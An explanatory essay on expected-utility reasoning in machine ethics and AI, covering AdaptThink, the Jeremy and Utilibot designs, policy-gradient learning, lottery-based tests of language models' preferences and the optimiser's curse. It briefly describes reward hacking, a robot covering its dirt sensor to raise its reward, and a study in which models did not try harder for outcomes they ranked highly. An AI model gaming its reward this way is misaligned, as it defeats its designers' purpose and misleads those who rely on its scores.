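Many language models now learn a stopping rule. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. Early reasoning models wrote at length even about trivial sums.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to choose between reasoning at length and answering straight away. They rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, added a small bonus whenever the model skipped the reasoning, and measured its score against the original model's average on the same problem. The original model almost always reasoned at length, so they made it skip the reasoning in half of its training attempts. Otherwise, it would have had very few direct answers to learn from.

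Because of the bonus for skipping reasoning, training favours reasoning only when it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and a correct answer earns 1. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time without reasoning and 93 per cent with it, skipping earns 0.95 on average and reasoning earns 0.93, so training favours skipping. If the figures are 30 and 60 per cent, training favours reasoning. The model learns to recognise the kinds of problem on which reasoning has earned more reward, without ever calculating these averages for a new problem.

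On three sets of test problems, the average length of the model's responses fell by 53 per cent and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. The average length fell from 978 tokens to 480 on school-level problems, and from 12,073 to 6,679 on problems from a difficult American competition. The trained model skipped the reasoning on most of the school problems and on fewer than half of the competition problems, so it had learned to some extent to distinguish the two kinds.

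This is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful stopping rule without calculating the value of each step. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers could check the answer to every training problem and all wrong answers counted the same. A household robot trained with the same flat bonus would accept a small drop in accuracy as readily when choosing a dose of medicine as when deciding how strong to make a cup of tea. Its designers would have to make the reward depend on how a mistake would affect the owner, and most of the robot's decisions have no reference answers from which to learn that.

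## Machines built or trained to maximise expected utility

Designers of real systems have had to decide which number the machine should maximise and how to keep the calculation short. Some early machine ethicists wrote programs that calculated expected utility from figures people supplied. Designers of learning machines usually train the machine on rewards instead of programming in this calculation.

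### Jeremy

Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen wrote an early program based on act utilitarianism and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. The user listed the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user then entered the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale such as −2 to 2, its duration in days and its probability. Jeremy calculated

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

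over everyone affected, and recommended the action with the highest total.

Suppose a woman asks whether to go on a week's holiday or stay with a friend who has just left hospital.

| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Herself | 2 | 7 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Go | Friend | −1 | 7 | 0.9 | −6.3 |
| Stay | Herself | −1 | 7 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Stay | Friend | 2 | 7 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

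Going has a total of 4.9 and staying 7.7, so Jeremy recommends staying. Each total is an expected utility, and the program needed only a few multiplications to find it because the user had already listed the actions and predicted their effects.

Jeremy's designers thought that a machine might follow the theory better than people do, since people make mistakes in arithmetic, favour themselves and overlook options. Jeremy adds correctly and weights everyone equally, but the woman can still favour herself in the ratings she enters. If she wants her holiday and rates her friend's pleasure at 1 instead of 2, the total for staying falls to 2.1 and Jeremy recommends that she go. It also evaluates only the actions she thought of.

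The formula allows one probability per person, which is too few for Jill's choice between drugs. Drug B might cure John or kill him, so Jill would have to enter him twice, once for each outcome.

### The Utilibot's design

Cloos wanted his robot to find the probabilities itself. He divided its decision-making software, which he called the Wellnet, into four parts:

1. The User Network estimates the state of the person's health.
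2. The Environment Network keeps track of hazards in the home.
3. The Decision Network adds the robot's possible actions and the values of their outcomes.
4. The Planner turns all this into a Markov decision process and finds the best policy.

The User Network and the Environment Network are *dynamic* Bayesian networks, which repeat variables at successive moments, with arrows from each moment to the next. The User Network might start with a man's age and blood pressure and raise its probability of a stroke when a monitor he wears shows an abnormal heart tracing. The Environment Network might store the probability that he will fall if the kitchen floor is wet.

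Cloos chose particle filtering, a sampling method, to update these probabilities. The robot keeps a set of guesses about the present state, randomly simulates each one a step forward, and makes more copies of those that fit the latest readings. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of guesses, so the robot does not have to go through every combination of variables.

The Planner uses policy iteration. It starts with any policy, then calculates the expected value of each state under that policy and switches to a better act wherever it finds one. It repeats these two steps until no switch helps. The finished policy covers every state in the model, so the robot can look up what to do when the man falls.

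Cloos proposed scoring health from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs, and suggested −800 for a fever of 104 °F (40 °C). These scores put the outcomes in a sensible order, but expected utility also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the robot must choose between an option that is certain to result in the fever and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of death and an 11 per cent chance of perfect health. The gamble's expected utility is −890 + 110 = −780, which is higher than the fever's −800, so a robot that maximised expected utility using these scores would choose the gamble.

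The Utilibot was a design proposal, and Cloos reported no trials of a working robot. He left out much of what makes a utilitarian calculation difficult by restricting the first version to one user and three chores in a laboratory full of sensors. The robot would not have to weigh one person's well-being against another's until version 3.0, which would add a second person. Cloos postponed pleasure and pain to version 2.0, so the first robot would have maximised physical health. He also assumed that its sensors would detect every relevant state, and left planning with partial observation, which is PSPACE-complete, to version 2.0.

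Even the small model could contain errors that lead the robot to harm the patient. In a medical emergency, the robot would call for help, give the patient aspirin and oxygen, and send his readings to the hospital. Cloos called these actions non-threatening, and his main example was a stroke. But some strokes result from bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse, so doctors normally scan a stroke patient before giving it. If the network did not distinguish these strokes from others, the best policy in the model could include giving aspirin to a patient with bleeding in the brain.

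### Learning from rewards

In **reinforcement learning**, a machine tries things, receives a number called a reward after each attempt, and adjusts itself to get more reward. It learns from realised rewards, which depend on what actually happened, but the usual training methods push it towards the highest *expected* reward.

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the machine's policy, and let x be one complete run, including everything the machine does and everything that happens to it. If p_θ(x) is the probability of that run and R(x) its total reward, the expected reward is

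J(θ) = Σ_x p_θ(x) · R(x)

The machine cannot usually calculate this sum, because it does not know the probabilities and there are too many runs. The **policy-gradient identity** gives it a way to improve J without doing so:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x) · ∇ log p_θ(x)]

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which a small change to θ increases a quantity fastest. The expected reward can be raised by taking the change that would make each run more likely, multiplying it by the run's reward, and averaging over runs. The identity follows from the calculus rule ∇p = p · ∇ log p. Applying this rule to each term of J gives Σ_x p_θ(x) · R(x) · ∇ log p_θ(x), which is the average on the right.

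The logarithm turns the probability of a run into a sum of terms, some for the machine's choices and some for the world's responses. The world's terms do not contain θ, so they disappear from the gradient. The only probabilities needed to estimate the gradient are therefore those of the machine's own choices, since running the machine in the world already produces outcomes at their true frequencies.

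Suppose a machine learns to choose between Bob's two treatments, with a reward of −1 for each minute of pain. Treatment A always causes 10 minutes, and treatment B causes none nine times out of ten and 20 minutes otherwise. The machine chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so the machine chooses each treatment half the time, and ∇ log p is 0.5 for a run with B and −0.5 for a run with A.

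| Result | Frequency | Reward | ∇ log p | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 minutes of pain | 0.50 | −10 | −0.5 | +5 |
| B, no pain | 0.45 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B, 20 minutes of pain | 0.05 | −20 | +0.5 | −10 |

A positive push makes B more likely. The unlucky patient's outcome pushes the machine away from B even though B has the higher expected reward, but such patients are rare. The average push is 0.5 × 5 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 2, so on average the machine moves towards B. Differentiating the expected reward gives the same answer. If q is the probability of choosing B, the expected reward is −10 + 8q, and at θ = 0 it rises at a rate of 8 × 0.25 = 2 per unit of θ.

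Luck averages out only if the machine changes a little at a time or averages many runs before each change. If it added the whole push to θ after each patient and the first one reacted badly to B, θ would fall to −10. It would then choose B for about one in 22,000 patients, so it would have almost no chance to discover its mistake.

Designers can also reduce the effect of luck by subtracting a typical reward from each result. The average reward here is −6, and subtracting it changes the three pushes to +2, +3 and −7. The average push is still 2, but the variance falls from 13.5 to 4.5. AdaptThink compares a language model's score with the original model's average on the same problem, which serves a similar purpose.

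In training of this kind, the machine learns from experience instead of calculating. It gives many patients treatment A before it learns that B is better, so designers usually train it in a simulator, and it then learns the simulator's errors too. A disaster too rare to occur during training has no effect on the policy. Training by small improvements can also stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would do much better.

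### Whether a reinforcement learner is a utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argued that reinforcement learning makes a machine a hedonistic act utilitarian, one who counts only pleasure and pain. She pointed out that the machine and the utilitarian both judge a present act by the value of what it leads to. Both also use a simpler signal of what is good, reward for the machine and pleasure for the utilitarian. Since the consequences can't be known in advance, both rely on expected values.

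Reinforcement learners and utilitarians both maximise an expected value, but they differ in whose good that value measures. A utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure with equal weights, while a reinforcement learner adds up its own rewards. If reward resembles pleasure at all, the learner looks more like an egoist. For example, a machine rewarded only for a clean floor has no incentive to keep its owner from slipping on it.

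Roff's own example shows the difference. She imagines someone who pushes ahead in a queue because their time seems worth more to them, and presents this as a weakness of act utilitarianism. But an act utilitarian would have to count the other people's time too. If every customer takes two minutes, pushing past five people saves ten minutes and delays the others by ten minutes in total, so there is no net gain unless the person's time really is worth more than theirs.

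Roff concedes most of this later in the paper. She writes that the learner has no moral feelings, is not inherently social, and has only the reward signal and the instruction to maximise. That supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learners inherit the problems of maximising. She makes a good case for it with *reward hacking*, in which a machine finds a way to score well that its designer did not intend. She compares this to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experience they like. If pleasure is all that matters, a person should plug into it for life.

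The comparison with the experience machine is only partly apt, because the person in the machine really does feel pleasure. If a cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor with a cloth, its reward goes up but nobody is better off, so a hedonistic utilitarian would object.

A designer could make a learner's expected reward equal the utilitarian's expected utility by setting the reward to everyone's total well-being. This would require the common scale that Gips said nobody had. In practice, designers reward things they can measure, such as games won, sums done correctly or replies that human raters prefer.

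Roff also argues that separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure leads to inconsistency, but trained policies suggest otherwise. The designer uses expected reward as the standard during training, but the finished policy may map the machine's observations directly to acts, without adding up consequences. Other kinds of learner do estimate future rewards each time they choose.

### A planner that defends its choices in hindsight

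Some designers think a single sum is the wrong way to handle uncertainty. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) built a program based on an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Before acting, the program checks whether its choice would still be defensible in hindsight under each possible outcome.

In Hansson's example, you can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss and lose, you can still defend the choice, because you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. Taking the apple would mean passing up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

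The program compares every possible result of one act with every possible result of another. A result counts against an act only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the other act's result turn out better, or avoid breaking a rule that this one broke?
- Did the other act also have the better prospects beforehand?

The program chooses an act that is defensible in every possible result. If there is none, it chooses the act most likely to have a defensible result.

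Kolker and colleagues tested it on a university's automated library. A student logs in the night before a test. The library's records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book, so it is probably useful, but recommending it would use their data without permission. If the library recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of reading it. The student has a 0.7 chance of passing after reading it and a 0.3 chance otherwise. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

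The chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. The program made these choices when all the values were on one scale:

| Values | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others find out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others find out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Do not recommend |

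Each time, the program chose the act with the higher expected utility, and with a single scale it always will, unless acts tie. That act had the best prospects beforehand, so choosing it is defensible whatever the result. Any other act has at least one result worse than some result of the best act, and choosing it is not defensible if that result occurs. Suppose Jill prescribes drug A and B turns out to have been the cure. B would have had the better result, but its expected utility was −45 against A's 8, so her choice of A is still defensible.

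The method departs from expected utility when the designer adds rules or ranks some values above all others. In one trial, Kolker and colleagues made discovery by the others immeasurably worse than the student failing the test. The program then did not recommend the book, and by the same reasoning it would not do so even if the chance of discovery were one in a million. In another trial, they valued only passing but added a rule against misusing data. Every result of recommending the book now broke the rule, so recommending it had no chance of being defensible. Not recommending it was defensible if the student passed, which had a probability of 0.3, so the program did not recommend it.

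The program accepts verbal estimates such as "probable", which it treats as 75 per cent, give or take 12, so the designer doesn't need an exact figure. But the designer has to supply every possible result, because the program does no planning. The method makes choices easier to explain, but it doesn't make them easier to compute. The library problem has eight results for one act and two for the other, which makes 16 comparisons. Two thirty-step plans with a billion possible histories each would need 10^18 comparisons.

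### Testing language models with lotteries

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning to increase expected reward, but this does not guarantee that the finished model chooses as if it were maximising the expected utility of anything. Researchers have tested whether models choose this way by offering them choices between outcomes, including **lotteries**, in which each outcome has a stated probability.

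Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 written outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

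P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's mean is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means one set of utilities can account for most of the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole. For an expected-utility maximiser, this should equal the expected utility calculated from the separate outcomes. The gap between the two was smaller in larger models, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. Across models, the gap in lotteries with unstated probabilities had a correlation of −0.676 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

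In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

A correlation shows that the gap between a lottery's measured utility and its expected utility shrinks as models improve, but the gap may still be large. The test also depends on the utility scale. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes in the same order as 0, 1 and 3, but a fifty-fifty lottery between the best and the worst should be worth 1 on the first scale and 1.5 on the second. Mazeika and colleagues derive their scale from how consistently a model chooses, so a gap could mean that the model violates expected utility or that consistency is a poor measure of how strongly it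 prefers one outcome to another.

The fitted utilities were certainly not utilitarian. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether language models satisfy four axioms that together imply expected-utility maximisation. One of them, independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when a third lottery is mixed into both with the same probability. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum.

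The same model strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This could be consistent with maximising expected utility if the model thought the unknown odds were worse. But if it still preferred the known gamble after the winning and losing results of the unknown one were swapped, no single probability could explain both choices.

Prompting also easily changed its behaviour. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. In one transcript, when it had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it should answer "indifferent" because it cannot receive money, but then chose the $30. That choice is only weak evidence that the model wants money.

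Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. One option might return 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. This does not necessarily conflict with Qwen3-4B's close attention to averages, because the tasks were different and Buchanan and Foster made the models answer with a single token and no reasoning. Risk aversion is also compatible with expected utility, as the dam example with the square root showed.

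The twelve models ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. However, changing an option's place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. This affects the choice itself only when two options are nearly equal. The effect of order also suggests a weakness in Mazeika and colleagues' method of averaging over both orders, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched the target. A designer can therefore train a model towards a particular utility function, at least for a narrow set of choices.

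Language models' numerical answers seem to be less consistent than their choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model's average judgements about single items and about pairs of offers do not fit one stable utility in dollars. If a model values one item at $30 and another at $20, it should put the difference at $10 when asked about the pair. A robot that multiplies such figures by probabilities would get different expected utilities depending on how its designer phrased the questions.

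### From stated choices to behaviour

A model that chooses consistently may still not act to bring about what it chose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, using the same kind of analysis as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

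An expected-utility maximiser that can improve its work without giving anything up should try harder for an outcome it ranks higher. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the models' work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the outcome on offer made no detectable difference. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better.

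A defender of the fitted utilities could reply that the models did not believe in the sponsor. If a model thinks its essay has almost no chance of affecting anything, even a perfect maximiser has no reason to try harder. The models did respond to some prizes, doing worse work when success would fund something harmful, but this may not show that they believed the offer, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm. The study also used choices between outcomes that were certain, so it does not test how models handle lotteries. The study does show that a utility function fitted to answers about hypothetical outcomes can be a poor guide to what a model will do when given a task.

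In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) proposed measuring how closely a model follows expected utility, instead of whether it does. In his formula, the probability of choosing an act is proportional to exp(α · EU), where EU is the act's expected utility and α is the model's sensitivity to it. If one of two acts has an expected utility 1 unit higher, a model with α = 0 chooses the better act half the time, one with α = 1 chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and one with α = 5 chooses it more than 99 per cent of the time.

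Helzner found that a realistic number of choices can reveal α fairly precisely while leaving the model's beliefs and values uncertain. A model may refuse a bet because it assigns a low probability to winning or a low value to the prize, and many combinations of the two explain its choices almost equally well. He tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and gambles on coloured balls. He checked whether α changed with *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found a clear pattern in two of the four combinations of model and task. He presents this as an illustration of the method and does not rank the models.

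This uncertainty about beliefs matters for safety because a machine with a very high α can still be as badly mistaken as the overconfident robot that prescribed drug B.

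## Whether limited computation undermines the utilitarian design

Unlike Jeremy, a machine that has to list its own acts and predict their effects relies on horizons, samples, learned estimates or fixed rules, so it never completes the full calculation. A critic of the utilitarian design could make three charges on this basis:

1. The machine will not always find the best act.
2. Nobody can tell how far its choice falls short of the best.
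3. Its shortcuts make it something other than a utilitarian.

A machine that lacks the computation to find the best action may still have a guarantee on how far its choice falls short. For example, a navigation program may miss the fastest route but be guaranteed to find one that takes at most a minute longer. A machine may also have utility as its only goal without comparing the utility of its options, just as a driver who follows the signposts instead of comparing routes may still care only about arriving early.

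### Missing the best act

The complexity results support the objection that a machine will sometimes miss the best act, at least if it has to handle any situation. But Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible applies to more than utilitarian ones. He also analysed machines that follow duties and machines that learn virtues, and both run into intractable problems.

A machine that reasons from duties has to determine whether it can fulfil them all. If each duty is a condition on yes-or-no facts, this task is the same satisfiability problem as the nurses' rota. Some formal languages for duties can also express who brings about a result, and for at least one of these languages, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a set of statements is consistent.

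Duties that depend on how others behave are also hard to compute. Suppose two hospital robots meet in a corridor that is too narrow for both. If one waits and the other goes, neither would gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. This game has two such equilibria, depending on which robot waits, and they are easy to find. In large games, it is NP-complete to determine whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain payoff, and Stenseke reports that the approximate version is NP-complete too.

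Virtue ethics starts from character, which people develop through practice, so Stenseke treats it as a problem of learning from examples. Suppose a robot learns to recognise courageous acts from cases that people have labelled, each described by 20 yes-or-no features such as "the person was in danger". If one of the rules the robot considers is correct, a sufficient number of examples is

n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

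where |H| is the number of rules, ε is the share of new cases that the robot may get wrong, and δ is the permitted chance of doing worse than that. If a rule is a list of features that must be present or absent, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, rules. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 500 examples are enough. If the robot instead considers every possible way of classifying the combinations of features, the formula gives about 14.5 million.

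The formula gives the number of examples the robot needs but leaves out the computation needed to learn from them. Suppose courage can take either of two forms, each with its own list of features. The robot then needs at most 939 examples, but finding a pair of lists that fits them is NP-hard in general. A machine that has already learned its dispositions can respond almost instantly, because it did the difficult computation during training.

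Duty-based machines that work quickly have had similar help. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a defence of utilitarian machines, the philosopher Gary Comstock describes EthEl, a robot that Michael and Susan Anderson designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. EthEl scores each act from −2 to 2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting her autonomy. Soon after a missed dose, a reminder scores −1 in total because it is slightly disrespectful and does no good yet, while leaving her alone scores 2. Once the delay threatens her health, a reminder scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Experts in ethics agreed on four of the 18 possible cases, the mirror images of those four supplied four more, and a learning program generalised from these to the rest. The sums are as short as Jeremy's because, in both cases, people had already judged what mattered and by how much.

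These results defend utilitarianism against the claim that duties or virtues take little computation. They don't show that a utilitarian machine is good enough to use, because it and a machine built on duties or virtues could both be inadequate. A designer can also build neither machine and leave the decision to a person.

Limited computation is a somewhat greater problem for a utilitarian robot than for one that follows rules. A robot can obey "do not open a patient's letters" by checking the act it is about to perform, but it has to consider the alternatives to tell that an act is the best. Stenseke accepts that simple rules allow efficient decisions, but points out that somebody has to justify the rules first, which can be as complicated as anything a utilitarian does.

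Rules can also conflict. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that this disqualifies a machine based on Kant's ethics, because it has no way to choose between two duties that apply equally. It might stop and call for help, but that is no use if nobody is supervising it. He says a consequentialist machine can always decide what to do. This is an advantage in a case like the household robot's, but he overstates it. As we have seen, some acts have no defined expected utility, and ranges of probability can leave two acts unranked. EthEl also shows that a duty-based machine can settle conflicts if its designers give it a way to weigh the duties.

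### A guarantee on the shortfall

A designer who cannot promise the best act may still be able to promise one close to it. Let Q(a) be the robot's estimate of EU(a), and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than *e*. Let *b* be the best act and *c* the act with the highest estimate, which the robot chooses. Then

EU(c) ≥ Q(c) − e ≥ Q(b) − e ≥ EU(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the estimate for *c* is at most *e* too high, the second because *c* has the highest estimate, and the third because the estimate for *b* is at most *e* too low. So the chosen act is worth at most 2*e* less than the best one. The loss can come very close to this limit. If *e* is 1, the robot might estimate 9 for an act worth 10 and 9.01 for an act worth 8.01, and lose 1.99 by choosing the second.

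Even a large *e* may be harmless. In Jill's case, drug A is worth 8 and each of the others is worth −45, so errors of up to 26 in every estimate could not change her choice. If a robot stops searching early and settles for an act whose estimate is within *s* of the highest, it loses at most 2*e* + *s*. But the guarantee covers only the acts whose values the robot has estimated, and the best act may not be among them.

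The methods for shortening the calculation sometimes give a value for *e*. For example, the 2,936 simulated runs of each ten-step plan gave an *e* of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent confidence. The plan that looks best is then within 0.1 of the best plan, if the simulator is correct.

For many other problems, nobody can supply a useful *e*. Estimating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general, and Stenseke concludes that even approximate solutions to many moral problems are intractable. A designer who is clueless about an act's distant effects cannot put any limit on the error. The objection that nobody knows the shortfall is therefore correct for total well-being over all time, but a designer can answer it for a well-understood task with a fixed horizon.

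We can often compare two machines without knowing how far either is from perfect. A hospital could assign patients at random to a robot or to the usual care and compare the two groups' health a year later. Della Foresta suggests a standard of this kind when he says that the goal is a machine at least as ethical as a human being, and that humans manage to be consequentialists without being omniscient. Such a trial is a sensible test for replacing a nurse on a particular ward. However, it measures only the effects that appear while it runs, and a robot's mistakes would be repeated across ten thousand homes, unlike one nurse's.

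### Why the best-looking act disappoints

Even if each estimate is correct on average, when there is no limit on the errors, a robot that searches for the best option tends to choose one it has overestimated, as with learned estimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the **optimiser's curse** in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from another paper that show how large the effect can be. Suppose several acts are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three acts and 1.54 with ten.

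As before, *b* is the act with the highest expected utility, and *c* is the chosen act, which has the highest estimate. Since EU(b) is at least EU(c) and Q(c) is at least Q(b), the overestimate for *c*, Q(c) − EU(c), is at least Q(b) − EU(b). The estimate for *b* is correct on average, so Q(b) − EU(b) averages zero, and the average overestimate for *c* cannot be negative.

The robot may still have chosen well. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results that show the difference for three acts whose true values are equally spaced. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

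| Gap between neighbouring acts | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best | Average loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | all equally good | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The overestimate is largest when the acts are equally good, but then the choice does not matter. When the acts differ widely in value, the robot seldom chooses the wrong one. The loss is greatest when the difference is about the size of a typical estimation error.

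The curse is more harmful when the robot's estimates are more accurate for some options than for others. Suppose the robot knows that an existing treatment is worth exactly 1. Ten new treatments are all worth 0, but the robot's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one new treatment will look better than the existing one about 82 per cent of the time. A robot that trusts its estimates will then choose a new treatment, and the patient will lose 1 unit.

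A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online post, describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first is correctly labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but someone labelled each of them by rolling two 20-sided dice and adding the difference to the true number. The highest of these nine labels is 60, and anyone who picks that box gets 5 coins fewer than the first box holds.

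As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Suppose boxes like these hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice add an error with a standard deviation of about 8.2, so the label should get a weight of 25/(25 + 66.5), or about 27 per cent. The corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 45 + 0.27 × 15, or about 49, so the right choice is the box labelled 50.

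The correction is only as accurate as the prior expectation. If the number of coins usually varied with a standard deviation of 10, the corrected estimate would be 54, and the robot would still pick the wrong box. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. A robot that has made thousands of cups of tea can get them from its own records, but there may be no records for a new kind of emergency.

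Limited computation makes the optimiser's curse worse, because every extra act the robot considers leaves less computation for the others. Suppose it has time for 3,000 simulated runs. It can run each of three acts 1,000 times, but each of thirty acts only 100 times, which makes the typical error about three times as large. If the acts are equally good, the highest of the thirty estimates is about two standard deviations too high, and this overestimate is more than seven times as large as with three acts. The robot can check for an overestimate by running fresh simulations of the winning act before it commits. The winner's earlier luck does not affect the new runs, so their average is a fair estimate of what the simulator predicts.

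### Rules as stored calculations

R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism is an established answer to the charge that a machine that uses shortcuts is not utilitarian. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the *critical* level, someone with full information and plenty of time works out which act has the best consequences. At the *intuitive* level, people follow rules and habits. He called the ideal critical thinker an archangel and the purely intuitive one a prole. Since people are usually short of time and knowledge, he thought they should train themselves to follow good rules in everyday life.

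The philosopher Gary Varner calls these "intuitive level system" (ILS) rules. ILS also stands for instrument landing system, which guides pilots who cannot see the runway.

In a machine, a rule of this kind can be the stored result of a calculation. Before the robots go on sale, their designer could spend a month working out whether a robot should call an ambulance at once or investigate first when someone falls and cannot speak clearly. If calling at once does more good on average, she stores that as a rule, which the robot can apply in a fraction of a second. She has chosen the rule for its effects on everyone's well-being, just as she would choose a bounded-optimal program.

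A stored rule can go out of date. Stenseke uses "optimistic conservatism" for the assumption that a rule that has worked well will continue to do so, and that no better one is available. The designer needs a way to discover that ambulances have become slower or that a new home treatment works.

A more serious objection is that a machine that follows a rule only when this seems to maximise utility will sometimes break the rule when it shouldn't. Suppose a care robot has a rule against restraining patients who want to leave. In one case in 1,000, restraint would save the patient from disaster, for a gain of 100 units of utility; in all the others, it would do 50 units of harm. The robot recognises every genuine exception, but it also mistakes 1 in 100 of the other cases for exceptions. In 100,000 cases, it finds the 100 genuine exceptions, for a gain of 10,000 units, and restrains 999 people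 by mistake, for a loss of 49,950. It would have done far better to obey the rule every time.

A utilitarian can reply that this robot has miscalculated. Only about 9 per cent of the cases that look like exceptions are genuine, so breaking the rule in such a case has an expected utility of 0.09 × 100 − 0.91 × 50, or about −36. A robot that takes its own error rate into account will keep the rule for utilitarian reasons. This is much the same correction as for the optimiser's curse, since the apparent exceptions are the cases in which breaking the rule looks best.

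The reply works only if the robot has an accurate estimate of its error rate. A relative who wants a patient to stay could learn which symptoms the robot treats as an emergency and describe them to it, and the old error rate would no longer apply. The designer can guard against this by preventing the robot from overriding the rule, but it will then let the 100 patients in danger walk out. If she has compared the two robots and found that the one that cannot break the rule does less harm, she is not guilty of what Smart called "rule worship", which is obeying a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

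The obedient robot can be called utilitarian if its designer would drop the rule on learning that it lowers total well-being, because the rule then stores the result of a utilitarian calculation. If she would keep it anyway, the rule is a duty. Two robots could therefore run identical programs today, one on a utilitarian basis and one not, until evidence that the rule lowers well-being leads one designer to change it.

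### What counts as good enough

Comstock's alternative to EthEl is HedonMed, an imaginary machine whose one duty is to *satisfice* expected welfare. To satisfice is to choose an act that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term for choices by people who cannot examine every option.

"Good enough" needs a standard, and for a search a utilitarian can calculate one. Suppose the robot examines care plans one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each examination uses up 2 units through delay. If the best plan so far is worth T, one more examination improves on it by an average of

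(100 − T)² / 200

This equals 2 when T is 80, so the robot should accept the first plan worth at least 80. If each examination used up 8 units, it should accept the first plan worth at least 60. The robot settles for less than the best available plan in order to maximise what is left after subtracting the units used in searching, so a utilitarian need not object.

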